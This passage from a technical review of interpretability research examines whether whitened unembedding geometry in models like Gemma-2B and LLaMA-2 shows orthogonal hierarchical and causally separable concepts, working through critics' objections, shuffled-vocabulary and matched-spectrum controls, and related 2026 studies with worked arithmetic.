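The slip is easy to repair. A feature vector v must satisfy v·g(y) = |v|² for every word y in its category. The sum has a dot product of 1 with each blegg but a squared length of 3. The average, (a + b + c)/3, has a dot product of 1/3 with each blegg and a squared length of 1/3, as required. Using averages throughout, with v_letter for the average of all six tokens, the four parts of the theorem become:

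| Part | Dot product | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | v_blegg·(v_lant − v_blegg) | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| (b) | v_blegg·(v_lant − v_nant) | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| (c) | (v_blegg − v_rube)·(v_lant − v_nant) | (1/3 − 1/3) − (0 − 0) = 0 |
| (d) | (v_blegg − v_letter)·(v_lant − v_blegg) | (1/3 − 1/3) − (1/6 − 1/6) = 0 |

Every part of Theorem 8 holds exactly even for made-up categories. Confirming the theorem in a model where this happens would give no evidence about whether the model uses the concepts.

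Park and colleagues subtract the mean before whitening, so the six averages add up to zero and cannot all be perpendicular. Each pair has a cosine of −1/5 after whitening, so the critics' statement that whitening makes them orthogonal is not strictly correct for this method. The critics' conclusion still holds, because subtracting the mean lowers every dot product between two averages by the same 1/6. Each part of the theorem involves a difference between averages, so the 1/6 cancels.

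In Gemma-2B, siblings such as mammal and bird have similar vectors. This is not true of the example, where the vectors for the siblings lant and nant are perpendicular (or have a cosine of −1/5 after centring).

### 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions

Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so the exact result does not apply to it. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that whitening will still make most token vectors almost orthogonal, because random vectors in high dimensions are. They conclude that Theorem 8 should hold for invented categories, with errors of order 1/√d.

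This is correct for a random matrix, and it explains their third experiment. Applying it to a trained model requires assuming that the vectors of related words are arranged as if at random, which is the point in dispute. Whitening does not guarantee this. With k tokens, it ensures that the squared dot products of one token's vector g(y) with all k whitened vectors add up to k|g(y)|². If all the whitened vectors have about the same length, the squared cosines between one token and the whole vocabulary, including itself, add up to about k/d.

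| Model | Tokens k | Dimensions d | Total k/d | Left for other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six letters | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 256,128 | 2,048 | 125 | 124 |

A token's squared cosine with itself is 1. With six letters in six dimensions, each letter's squared cosines add up to 1, so its cosine with every other letter must be zero. In Gemma-2B, 124 remains for the other tokens. Spread evenly, that would give each a cosine of about 0.022, the chance level. Alternatively, a word could have a cosine of 0.5 with 496 related words and be exactly orthogonal to the rest. Whitening allows both arrangements, and only the model's training determines which is closer to the truth. In LLaMA-2-7B, the remainder is enough for a cosine of 0.5 with only 27 other tokens, so the critics' exact case is a better guide to LLaMA-2-7B, the model in the first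 paper, than to Gemma-2B, the model they tested.

A trained model could also violate Theorem 8 by a wide margin, so the cosine between v_animal and v_mammal − v_animal is worth measuring. If v_animal were (3, 0) and v_mammal were (4, 4), for instance, the cosine would be 0.24 instead of zero. But a small cosine has to be compared with what the same word lists would give without meaning, and Park and colleagues added controls for this comparison in autumn 2024.

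### The demand for values below chance

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* proposes a stricter standard, under which inner products count as evidence only if they are clearly smaller than O(1/√d). This does not literally define a threshold, because O(1/√d) describes how a quantity shrinks as d grows and leaves out the constant. The natural reading is that cosines in Gemma-2B should be well below 1/√d, which is 0.022.

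A realistic experiment is unlikely to meet that standard, even if the theory is exactly right. As with the 27 concepts, noise from limited word lists would usually give two orthogonal concepts a measured cosine of around 0.02.

The standard also covers only cosines of zero, but a theory of meaning in the vocabulary can be tested by which cosines are large as well. For two unrelated lists with no words in common, a random matrix gives a typical cosine of 0.022 whatever their labels. It cannot make mammal more similar to bird than to furniture. Gemma-2B does make related categories more similar, as the WordNet test found, and the cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy is a small example from the critics' own word lists. None of their three experiments compared related with unrelated pairs.

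Such contrasts refute the broad claim that whitening makes everything look alike, but they do not support the narrower claim that separable concepts have causal inner products of zero.

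## Shuffled vocabularies and split word lists: the authors' controls, 2024–2025

In October 2024, between the critics' two posts, Park and colleagues revised their WordNet paper and added the controls that the June version lacked. Park conceded on the forum that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines". The final version of February 2025 contains three controls:

- **A random parent.** The vectors stay as they are, but a randomly selected category takes the place of each category's parent.
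- **A shuffled vocabulary.** Each token receives the unembedding vector of another token chosen at random. The word lists don't change, so every mammal word is still on the animal list, but the vector for "dog" may now be the one that belonged to "Tuesday".
- **Separately sampled lists.** For each category, Park and colleagues estimate the feature vector from a random 70 per cent of its words, drawn independently of the sample for its parent. They do this with both the original and the shuffled vocabulary.

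Shuffling the vocabulary is a stricter control than the critics' untrained matrix because it leaves the whitening unchanged. The covariance matrix used for whitening does not depend on which token has which vector.

These are the results for nouns in Gemma-2B:

| Measurement | Original vocabulary | Shuffled vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words (theory: 1) | close to 1 | close to 0 |
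| Cosine between siblings | clearly positive | close to 0 |
| Cosine between v_child − v_parent and v_parent, full lists | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| The same, separate 70% samples | close to 0 | about −0.2 |
| The same, random parent | far from 0 | not tested |

Park and colleagues state only one of these values, −0.2, as a number and show the rest in plots. They repeated the comparisons for verbs and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, with similar results.

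Simple arithmetic predicts most of the right-hand column if we assume that the whitened vectors in a shuffled vocabulary are perpendicular to one another with squared length d, and that a category's feature vector is the plain average of its words' vectors. The second assumption is reasonable because shuffled words vary about equally in all directions, so the estimate should stay close to the average. Park and colleagues make this calculation for full lists. The other calculations below are not in their papers.

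### Held-out words and siblings

The words used to estimate a feature vector always have an average projection of 1 onto it. If v is the average of g(y) over a list, then the average projection v·g(y)/|v|² over that list is v·v/|v|² = 1. Therefore, only held-out words can show that a category has a feature vector. In a shuffled vocabulary, a held-out word is perpendicular to every word in the average, so its projection should be 0, as Park and colleagues found.

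This control works well because the list lengths, estimator and whitening are the same for both vocabularies, so none of them can explain why held-out words in the original vocabulary have projections close to 1. But shuffling individual tokens also separates "dog" from "dogs" and "Dog", so some of the difference may arise because forms of the same word have similar vectors.

The sibling comparison also supported the theory. In the shuffled vocabulary, cosines were visible only between categories and their ancestors. The paper enlarges the heatmap for fifteen animal categories, from "chordate" to "even-toed ungulate", and the similarity between siblings disappeared there too.

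The cosines that remained come from shared words. If a parent has r times as many words as its child, the average vectors satisfy

v_child·v_parent = |v_parent|² = |v_child|²/r,

so their cosine is 1/√r. That is 0.71 for a parent with twice as many words and 0.32 for one with ten times as many. A high cosine between "mammal" and "animal" is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about mammals.

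Siblings can share words too, because a word with two meanings may be on both lists. The shuffle preserves these overlaps, so any similarity they cause would also appear in the shuffled heatmap. Since the sibling cosines there were close to zero, shared words cannot explain the similarity between siblings in the original vocabulary.

### A random parent

If the parent is an unrelated vector of the same length as the child, the cosine between v_child − v_parent and v_parent is −0.71, as calculated earlier. For unequal lengths it is

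−|v_parent| / √(|v_child|² + |v_parent|²),

which is always negative, and approaches −1 when the false parent is much longer than the child.

The caption of one of the critics' emotion-word plots stated that v_sadness was perpendicular to v_sadness − v_joy, but Park found a cosine of 0.68 between them. If we treat joy as the child and sadness as its false parent, the cosine becomes −0.68, close to the −0.71 expected for unrelated vectors.

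Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality in the original vocabulary is not simply a by-product of high dimension. They are right, but their control was almost certain to give the result it did, because a random parent would give a large negative cosine in an untrained matrix as well.

The random-parent control also doesn't address the critics' main argument. The made-up categories in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* were nested, so every "lant" was also a "blegg", but a random parent usually does not contain the child's words. Testing the critics' claim requires meaningless categories that are still nested, which the shuffled vocabulary provides.

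### Why nested lists give zero

With full lists, the shuffled vocabulary was as orthogonal as the original one. Park and colleagues explain this in an appendix, using the example of a child category {dog, sandwich, running} and a parent {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}.

The child vector gives each of its three tokens a weight of 1/3, and the parent vector gives each of its six a weight of 1/6. The difference v_child − v_parent therefore has a weight of 1/6 on each of the child's three tokens and −1/6 on each of the parent's other three. Its dot product with v_parent is 3 × (1/6)(1/6)d − 3 × (1/6)(1/6)d = 0, as in the critics' six-letter example.

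The same cancellation occurs for lists of any size. If the child has N_a words and the parent has N_b more, the two terms have the same magnitude, N_b d/(N_a + N_b)², and opposite signs.

This confirms the critics' prediction for made-up categories. It also means the near-zero cosines for full lists, including those in an untrained matrix, are not evidence of semantic structure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they had defined a hierarchy by set inclusion, but say they are mainly interested in the natural hierarchy of meanings.

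### What separate samples do to a shuffled vocabulary

Park and colleagues sampled the parent and child word lists independently to separate meaning from set inclusion. As a result, some words in the child's sample are missing from the parent's, although they belong to both categories.

Let the child have n words and the parent rn. The samples contain 0.7n and 0.7rn words, and on average 0.49n words are in both. The dot product of the two averages is therefore

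v_child·v_parent = 0.49n d / (0.7n × 0.7rn) = d/(rn),

the same as with full lists. However, the parent vector is now an average of fewer words, so its squared length rises from d/(rn) to d/(0.7rn). The dot product of v_child − v_parent with v_parent is no longer zero but

d/(rn) − d/(0.7rn) = −(0.3/0.7) d/(rn).

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine of

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4).

| Size of parent relative to child, r | Full lists | Separate 70% samples |
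|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The reported value of about −0.2 corresponds to a parent with 2.7 times as many words as its child, so the shift is about what we should expect from shuffled vectors.

Park and colleagues call a cosine of −0.2 highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space. It is about nine times the chance level, but its size depends on how many words they left out. For samples containing a fraction f of each list, the formula becomes −(1 − f)/√(r + 1 − 2f). At r = 2, this gives −0.09 for 90 per cent samples and −0.35 for 50 per cent samples. The important result is that the cosine stayed near zero for the original vocabulary but not for the shuffled one.

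Tests of part (d) of the theorem, which covers successive steps down the hierarchy, showed the same contrast. For shuffled vectors, the calculation gives −0.27 if each category is half the size of the one above it.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reproduced the result in Gemma-2B. With independent 70 per cent samples, the cosines were concentrated near zero for true parents, and shuffling either the parents or the vectors moved them away from zero.

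### Zero on average for any vectors

Averages have another property that makes the near-zero values less informative, and it doesn't require token vectors to be random or perpendicular. Suppose that a parent's N words are divided among subcategories of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, with no word left over or counted twice. The parent's average is then the size-weighted average of the subcategories' averages:

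N v_parent = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …

Now take the dot product of each difference v_i − v_parent with v_parent, multiply it by n_i, and add up the results:

Σ n_i (v_i − v_parent)·v_parent = N|v_parent|² − N|v_parent|² = 0.

The weighted sum is therefore zero for any vectors, so if one subcategory has a positive dot product, at least one other must have a negative one.

If a parent has two subcategories of equal size, with v_mammal = (3, 4) and v_bird = (1, 0), then v_animal = (2, 2). The cosine in part (a) is 0.95 for mammals and −0.95 for birds, so the theorem fails badly for both, but the two cosines average exactly zero.

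The useful information is therefore in how widely the cosines spread around zero. With plain averages, part (a) holds for every subcategory only if all of them have the same average projection onto the parent vector, so that mammals as a group are no more or less "animal" than birds. A vocabulary could easily violate this condition. For example, if the average mammal lay at 5 along the animal direction and the average bird at 4, and each was also 4 away from the animal vector at right angles to it, the cosines between the animal vector and each group's difference from it would be 0.12 for mammals and −0.12 for birds.

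In a shuffled vocabulary with full lists, the spread of the cosines should be close to the chance level of 0.022, since subcategories differ only by accident. The spread could well be wider in the original vocabulary, because real subcategories differ systematically. The standard deviation of the cosines for each vocabulary would therefore be useful, but Park and colleagues do not report it.

WordNet does not meet the conditions exactly. Some words belong to the parent but to none of the subcategories with at least 50 words, and others belong to several. The plots also count every category equally, and the feature vectors are not plain averages. The mean cosine can therefore differ from zero, but one would still expect it to be close to zero for almost any vocabulary.

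### What surviving the split establishes

With the original vocabulary, the cosine may have stayed near zero when the lists were sampled separately because the words in a category share a component. If each word also has an individual part unrelated to those of other words, sampling 70 per cent of the list changes only the average of the individual parts. If the shared component is large enough, the sampled vector is nearly the same as the full one, and the cosine stays close to its value for full lists.

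We can relate this to the held-out words. Let h be the share of the sampled vector's squared length that comes from the shared component. The average held-out word then has a projection of h on the scale where 1 is the theory's prediction, because its individual part is unrelated to those in the sample. If the same share applies to v_child − v_parent, and the shared parts satisfy part (a), the cosine for separate samples is

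−0.3(1 − h) / √(r − 0.4).

| Projection of held-out words, h | Cosine with separate samples, r = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 (shuffled vocabulary) | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 |
| 0.75 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | −0.02 |

Park and colleagues had already found held-out projections close to 1, so it is not surprising that the cosines persisted when the word lists were split. Both tests largely measure whether a category's words share a component that carries over to words not used in the estimate.

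The result still matters because it refutes the claim that whitening makes trained and meaningless vocabularies look alike. The shuffled vocabulary rules out the dimension and the estimator as causes, and similar vectors for forms of the same word can explain at most part of it. If every word had four forms with identical vectors, such as "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs", and the shuffle kept those forms together, the predicted cosine at r = 2 would be about −0.09. This would explain more than half of the difference between −0.24 and zero, but the vectors of real forms are not identical, and many words have fewer than four single-token forms.

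Any group of words with similar vectors would have a shared component, including a group chosen by frequency or spelling. A shared component therefore does not have to represent a concept that the model treats as a unit.

The parent category need not be meaningful at all. Let its list consist of equal numbers of dog breeds and currencies, and suppose that these two groups have unrelated vectors of equal length:

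v_dog = (6, 0), v_currency = (0, 6), v_parent = (3, 3).

Then v_dog − v_parent = (3, −3), which is perpendicular to v_parent, and the same is true for currencies. This would also hold under separate sampling, because the average of each group carries over to new words. The held-out projections would be right too, since an average dog word gives (6, 0)·(3, 3)/18 = 1, and so does an average currency word.

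The two subcategories of this made-up parent have a cosine of zero, whereas siblings in WordNet are similar in Gemma-2B. The sibling heatmap is therefore better evidence than the orthogonality plot that the vocabulary reflects the hierarchy above the lowest level.

A further control could test this directly by keeping the words of each lowest-level category together, assigning these categories to parents at random, and building each parent's list from its new children. If the cosines were as close to zero as for the real hierarchy, orthogonality would show that the small categories are coherent, but not how they are organised into larger ones. The cosines might not be that close to zero, because unrelated groups of different sizes or lengths do not cancel exactly. If v_currency were (0, 4), for example, the cosines would be 0.38 and −0.38. Park and colleagues did not run this control. Their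 random parents do not contain the child's words, and their shuffle breaks up even the lowest-level categories.

None of the controls concerns causally separable concepts, so they provide only indirect support for the claim about pairs like language and gender.

### Shared words in the 27-concept heatmap

Park and colleagues did not shuffle the vocabulary in their first paper, but shared words could have a similar effect there. The 27 concepts are not nested, but many use the same kind of word on one side. For instance, verb⇒3pSg (with pairs like "accept" and "accepts") and verb⇒Ving ("add" and "adding") both start from the base form of a verb.

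Take three unrelated words a, b and c whose whitened vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The differences b − a and c − a have a dot product of

(b − a)·(c − a) = |a|² = 1,

and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. If two lists of pairs share all the words on one side, the mean differences have the same cosine of 0.5, however many pairs there are. When the shared word comes second in one concept and first in the other, as French does in English⇒French and French⇒German, the cosine is −0.5. The heatmap shows absolute values, so both cases would look the same.

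For lists of n₁ and n₂ pairs that share k words on one side and have no other repeated words, the absolute cosine is k/(2√(n₁n₂)). The paper gives the number of pairs for each concept but prints only one example, so the true overlaps are unknown. The following values are upper limits, calculated as if every word on the common side of the shorter list were also on the longer one:

| Two concepts | Number of pairs | Common side | Largest cosine from shared words alone |
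|---|---|---|---|
| verb⇒3pSg, verb⇒Ving | 32, 31 | base verb | 0.49 |
| verb⇒Ved, verb⇒V+able | 47, 6 | base verb | 0.18 |
| adj⇒comparative, adj⇒superlative | 19, 9 | adjective | 0.34 |
| English⇒French, French⇒German | 46, 35 | French word | 0.44 |
| French⇒German, French⇒Spanish | 35, 35 | French word | 0.50 |

These values would be easy to see on a colour scale that runs to 1.0, so shared words could produce part of the blocks along the diagonal even if the vectors had no meaning.

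The pattern within a block cannot show whether the cosines reflect meaning. The six verb inflections are all the possible contrasts between four forms: base, third person, -ing and past. Of the 15 pairs of contrasts, 12 share a form and three do not. Meaningless vectors would give cosines of up to 0.5 for the 12 and about zero for the three. But meaning alone would produce the same values if the model placed the four forms equally far apart, as in the earlier calculation for four languages. The language block has the same ambiguity.

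When the overlap is complete, even the size of the cosine cannot separate the two explanations. Let s be the share of each direction's squared length that comes from a true difference between forms, with the rest coming from individual words. If the forms are equally far apart, the expected cosine is

0.5s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5

for any value of s. With no words in common, it would be 0.5s, which is zero for meaningless vectors.

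Splitting the lists would therefore solve the problem. For example, one could estimate French⇒German from half of the French words and French⇒Spanish from the other half. A large cosine would then have to come from something French words have in common. Shuffling LLaMA-2's vocabulary and recomputing all 351 cosines would show how much of each block the overlaps can explain. Neither Park and colleagues nor their critics report running this shuffle on the 27 concepts.

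Shared words are unlikely to explain everything in the blocks. In the leave-one-out test, the directions for 26 of the 27 concepts carried over to new pairs, so s is above zero for almost every concept. Any table entry clearly above the limit would also require some similarity in meaning.

The shuffle would be less useful for separable concepts, because shuffled vectors would give cosines at the chance level, and noise makes these almost impossible to distinguish from a true zero. The split worked for nested categories because it moved the shuffled cosines to −0.2, away from the value the theory predicts.

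## Tests across languages and with randomised covariance matrices, 2026

The shuffled-vocabulary controls covered nested categories, not the opposed pairs used in the first paper. Two 2026 studies returned to opposed pairs. One measured causal inner products between contrasts among eight languages, and the other replaced the covariance matrix with a partly random one.

### Eight languages in three models

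In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues studied three open models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They chose four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). Each pair of languages gives one contrast, such as English⇒French, for a total of 28. Three other concepts, including male⇒female, bring the total to 31 directions, which give 465 pairwise inner products per model.

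In the heatmap for Qwen3-4B, most language contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The larger entries involved related languages, or languages that the model represents poorly. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they base their argument on the larger entries. They say these entries follow known linguistic relationships and so are unlikely to be noise, but they give no figures for this match.

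The near-zero entries are weaker evidence about separability than the paper suggests. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish have no language in common, but they are not causally separable by Park and colleagues' definition, because no word can be French and Spanish at once. None of the 378 pairs of language contrasts is causally separable. Only the 84 entries that pair a language contrast with one of the three other concepts can test the prediction. For pairs of this kind, the paper mentions an overlap between German and capitalisation, which Park and colleagues had already seen in LLaMA-2.

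The larger entries are what we would expect if languages in the same family are closer together. Let E, F, G and S be the average vectors for English, French, German and Spanish. Then

(F − E)·(S − G) = ½ (|E − S|² + |F − G|² − |E − G|² − |F − S|²).

If all the distances are equal, the cosine is zero. If the squared distance is 1 between families and 0.8 within them, the cosine is 0.2 or −0.2 when both contrasts cross between the families, as they do in 72 of the 210 pairs of contrasts with no language in common.

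Shared spelling could produce the same pattern. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and a model has only one unembedding vector for it. If English⇒Spanish and German⇒Portuguese share a fifth of their Romance words, the earlier formula for shared words gives a cosine of 0.1 even for meaningless vectors. Marinov and colleagues argue that their results are too consistent across contrasts and models to come from the word lists alone. But agreement between models does not rule this out, because "casa" is spelt the same way in every model.

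The heatmaps have no shuffled or random baseline to settle this. Random word pairs appear only in the test of whether each contrast has a direction. In that test, male⇒female separated cleanly from the random pairs, most language contrasts separated partly, and Dutch–Swedish separated more weakly.

The paper also reports that the languages in a family form a simplex that is approximately orthogonal to the direction for the whole family. As with the WordNet categories, meaningless nested lists would show much the same geometry.

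The test on Wikipedia text is more informative. Male⇒female did not separate French passages from Spanish ones, but Italian⇒Portuguese partly did, even though it involves neither language. This result does not depend on whitening. It shows that the model's language contrasts overlap in use. However, shared spellings may again contribute, because a Spanish text also raises the scores of Portuguese words spelt the same way.

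### Real and random eigenvectors

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) asked whether whitening helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. Their paper, *Concepts Whisper*, is a revised version of the one cited earlier for its uncentred covariance. They tested 17 models, from families including Llama 3.2, Qwen, Gemma 2 and Mistral, on English–French, Spanish–German, French–German and French–Spanish. They used the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' first paper, with 4 to 228 word pairs each.

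The plain method, called Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation Q that best matches one language's vectors to the other's, and applies it to the concept direction. The whitened version is

v_target = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v_source,

where Σ_source and Σ_target are computed from the unembedding vectors of each language's tokens. It whitens the source direction, rotates it, and then undoes the whitening with the target language's matrix.

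If this beat the plain method, there could be two reasons. The model's own high-variance axes might matter, or any matrix with equally uneven eigenvalues might do as well. The matched-spectrum control separates these two possibilities:

1. Write the real matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where Λ contains the eigenvalues and the columns of U are the eigenvectors.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix V, with every orientation equally likely.
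3. Form Σ_fake = VΛVᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues along random axes.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with fake matrices for both languages.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, whitening with covariance diag(100, 1) reduced the cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) from 0.98 to 0. If the eigenvalues stay at 100 and 1 but the covariance's axes turn by 45 degrees, the cosine after whitening is 0.999, because the matrix no longer shrinks the axis along which both vectors mostly lie.

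Acharya and colleagues made five random draws for each of the 68 combinations of model and language pair:

| | Real matrix | Random eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over plain alignment | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Mean gain over plain alignment | +0.0009 | +0.0010 |
| Win rate without English–French | 49.2% | 50.9% |

The real and random versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions, regardless of what those directions represent. But the random matrices damp randomly chosen directions rather than the model's high-variance ones, so this explanation does not fit the control. There is also hardly any benefit to explain, since both versions beat the plain method only about half the time.

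The regularisation may be responsible. Acharya and colleagues add 0.1 to every eigenvalue. If a model's unembedding vectors have a typical length of 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalues average 1/4,096 ≈ 0.0002, so the regularised matrix is almost a multiple of the identity. Whitening with it would change very little, whether the eigenvectors are real or random. If the typical length were 100, the eigenvalues would average 2.4, and adding 0.1 would matter much less. Comparing 0.1 with each model's eigenvalues would show how much whitening the test applied.

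### Whitening the wrong side

The experiment also differs from Park and colleagues' theory by whitening context-side vectors. It applies Σ^(−1/2), the transformation for unembedding vectors, to concept directions computed as differences between final-layer activations.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the weights of a linear probe and a difference between activations cannot be treated as the same kind of object without choosing an inner product. Both are lists of d numbers, but a change of coordinates transforms them in opposite ways, as it does context vectors and unembedding vectors.

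In Park and colleagues' theory, whitening multiplies unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2), so it has to multiply context vectors by Σ^(1/2) to leave the predictions unchanged. With covariance diag(100, 1), the concept directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have steering directions Σ⁻¹c equal to (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1):

| Transformation of the steering directions | Result | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) | −0.98 |
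| Multiply by Σ^(1/2) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| Multiply by Σ^(−1/2) | (0.01, 1) and (0.01, −1) | −0.9998 |

The second row agrees with the whitened concept directions. The third row uses the transformation from the transport experiment, which makes the distortion worse. A fairer test would swap the two exponents in the transport formula.

The experiment would not have measured orthogonality even if it had succeeded. Whitening could make English⇒French perpendicular to male⇒female without improving a rotation that already matches French activations to Spanish ones, or it could improve that match without making separable concepts orthogonal. The null result is therefore evidence against one practical use of whitening, under particular settings, and does not affect the evidence from the 27-concept heatmap.

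### High-variance words, low-variance activations

The second finding concerns where concept directions lie among the eigenvectors of Σ. Acharya and colleagues order the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance. For each k, they plot the share of a direction's squared length that lies along the first k eigenvectors against the share of total variance those eigenvectors account for. Their index is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal. It is positive when the direction lies more along high-variance eigenvectors, negative when it lies more along low-variance ones, and ranges from about −0.5 to 0.5.

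| Model | Random token pairs | Concept word pairs | Activation directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | +0.046 | −0.356 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | +0.103 | −0.140 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.117 | +0.073 | −0.389 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | +0.056 | −0.436 |

In all four models, differences between the words of a concept pair lay further towards the high-variance end than differences between random tokens (p < 0.0001). The index for random pairs was below zero, though it might be expected to be zero because their differences vary most where the vocabulary does. The uncentred matrix probably explains some of this shortfall, because it counts the mean vector as variance, while subtracting one token from another cancels the mean. If the mean direction held a fifth of the total, this alone would give an index of about −0.1. The effect would be the same for concept pairs, so the two columns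 can still be compared.

Random tokens are an imperfect baseline because many are rare words or fragments, while the concept lists contain ordinary words. Some of the gap may therefore reflect word frequency. Mismatched pairs from the same lists, such as "accept" and "adds", would not have this problem.

The negative values for activation directions should be compared with those for random directions. A random direction has a tenth of its squared length in the top tenth of the axes, but in Gemma-2-2B those axes account for 39.8 per cent of the variance. Random directions therefore score between −0.16 and −0.28 across the models. Activation directions scored lower than random ones in 13 of the 17 models, all except the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

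Acharya and colleagues cite linear probes as further support, but the probe weights for Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, nearly the same as the −0.175 for random directions in that model.

They call the contrast between words and activations a dual geometry. Park and colleagues' formula for steering directions, s = Σ⁻¹c, implies something similar, because it divides each component by the variance along its axis. In the two-dimensional example, the vector (10, 1) has 99 per cent of its squared length on the high-variance axis, while its steering direction, (0.1, 1), has 1 per cent there.

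However, the contrast only weakly supports that formula. Stretching one axis of the unembedding vectors tenfold and shrinking the same axis of the context vectors tenfold leaves the predictions unchanged, so opposite tilts can arise from the choice of coordinates. The activations also come from reading the words themselves, so the final-layer vector after "queen" is used to predict the next word, whereas Park and colleagues' steering directions concern contexts that lead to "queen".

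Acharya and colleagues also steered five models with the part of each concept direction that lay in the highest-variance tenth of the axes, and then with the part in the lowest-variance tenth. In Gemma-2-2B, at one strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 4.8 per cent and the low-variance part by 1.8 per cent. In four of the five models, the high-variance part raised perplexity significantly more at strengths that left the model usable. This is a practical reason for steering vectors to avoid high-variance axes, as Σ⁻¹c does, and it would hold even if the theory of separable concepts were wrong.

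### What whitening does to a high-variance concept

If the component shared by a concept's word pairs lies mostly on high-variance axes, whitening shrinks it more than it shrinks the differences specific to each pair. This makes the estimated direction noisier, which lowers the measured cosines between related concepts.

For example, suppose the common part of each concept lies on axes with variance 4, while the noise lies on axes with variance 1 and has nine times the squared length. Whitening divides the squared length of the common part by 4 and leaves the noise unchanged, so the ratio of noise to common part, in squared length, rises from 9 to 36. With 21 pairs per concept, the median in the LLaMA-2 test, a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.35 before whitening and 0.18 after it. Real concepts cannot all be affected this badly, because the directions for 26 of the 27 concepts still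 carried over to new pairs after whitening.

The invented spectra for Gemma-2B showed that dominant axes can also make unrelated concepts look similar before whitening. Whitening can therefore lower cosines by removing a spurious resemblance or by hiding a real one, and the concepts need not be separable in either case. The index cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how much of a direction lies on high-variance axes, but not whether two concepts' directions lie on the same axes.

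### The control that the heatmap lacks

Nobody appears to have published a matched-spectrum control for the 27-concept heatmap, though it would be easy to run. One would keep the 27 mean differences, replace Cov(γ) with a matrix that has the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, scale each direction to length one under the new inner product, and recompute the 351 cosines. Repeating this with many random draws would give a range for each entry in the heatmap.

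We can predict much of the result. Averaged over all orientations V, the inverse of the fake matrix is

average of VΛ⁻¹Vᵀ = (tr(Λ⁻¹)/d) I,

a multiple of the identity. Under this average, every pair of directions has its ordinary cosine. A single random draw adds an error of about √(1/p − 1/d), where p is the participation ratio of the inverse eigenvalues. For the three invented spectra used earlier for Gemma-2B, the typical cosines between directions for random word pairs are:

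| Eigenvalues | Ordinary | Real whitening | Random eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Half equal to 3, half equal to 1 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| One equal to 1,000, the rest equal to 1 | 0.33 | 0.022 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the real eigenvectors do much better than random axes, even though the word pairs are random, because they include the one axis that dominates the vocabulary. A random set of axes almost always misses it. The same would probably happen in Gemma-2B, where the ordinary dot product failed. Such a result is not evidence that the eigenvectors encode separable concepts.

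In LLaMA-2, most of the heatmap should stay close to zero with random eigenvectors, because it was close to zero without whitening. The large entries for word frequency should remain, and so should the low ordinary inner products of English⇒French with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish. Random error would hide these patterns only if the smallest eigenvalues were uneven enough.

The control would be more useful if it also included random word pairs, to show whether the real eigenvectors help separable concepts more than they help meaningless directions. A second addition could keep, say, the ten eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and randomise the other 4,086. If the heatmap then looked the same as under full whitening, most of the improvement would come from shrinking a few dominant axes.

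The most similar published test is a control in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), which concerns the lengths of whitened embeddings rather than the angles between concepts. It compares real embeddings with random Gaussian vectors that have the same covariance matrix, including its eigenvectors, and whitens both in the same way. Whitening both matters because the transformation is fitted to the vectors it is applied to. With 5,000 Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions, this fitting reduced the spread of their lengths from 0.707 to 0.649. LLaMA-2 has a similar number of tokens per dimension, 7.8 compared with 6.5 in that test.

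This control, if applied to the 27 concepts, would give every token a random vector but keep the word lists and the covariance. It would have the same uses and limits as a shuffled vocabulary.

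## Word co-occurrence as an explanation of the hierarchical geometry, 2026

Shuffling Gemma-2B's vocabulary removed the similarity between sibling categories, so the WordNet results depend on which word has which vector. This does not explain why training puts "bird" and "fish" close together. Park and colleagues derived the geometry from the requirement that adding the concept vector for "animal" should not change the odds between birds and fish. Nava and Wyart propose a simpler cause, that words for related things tend to appear near each other in text.

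### From counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart reduced English Wikipedia to its nouns and counted how often two of them came within 16 places of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the share of all counted pairs that consist of words i and j, and let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of the two words. Their measure of association is

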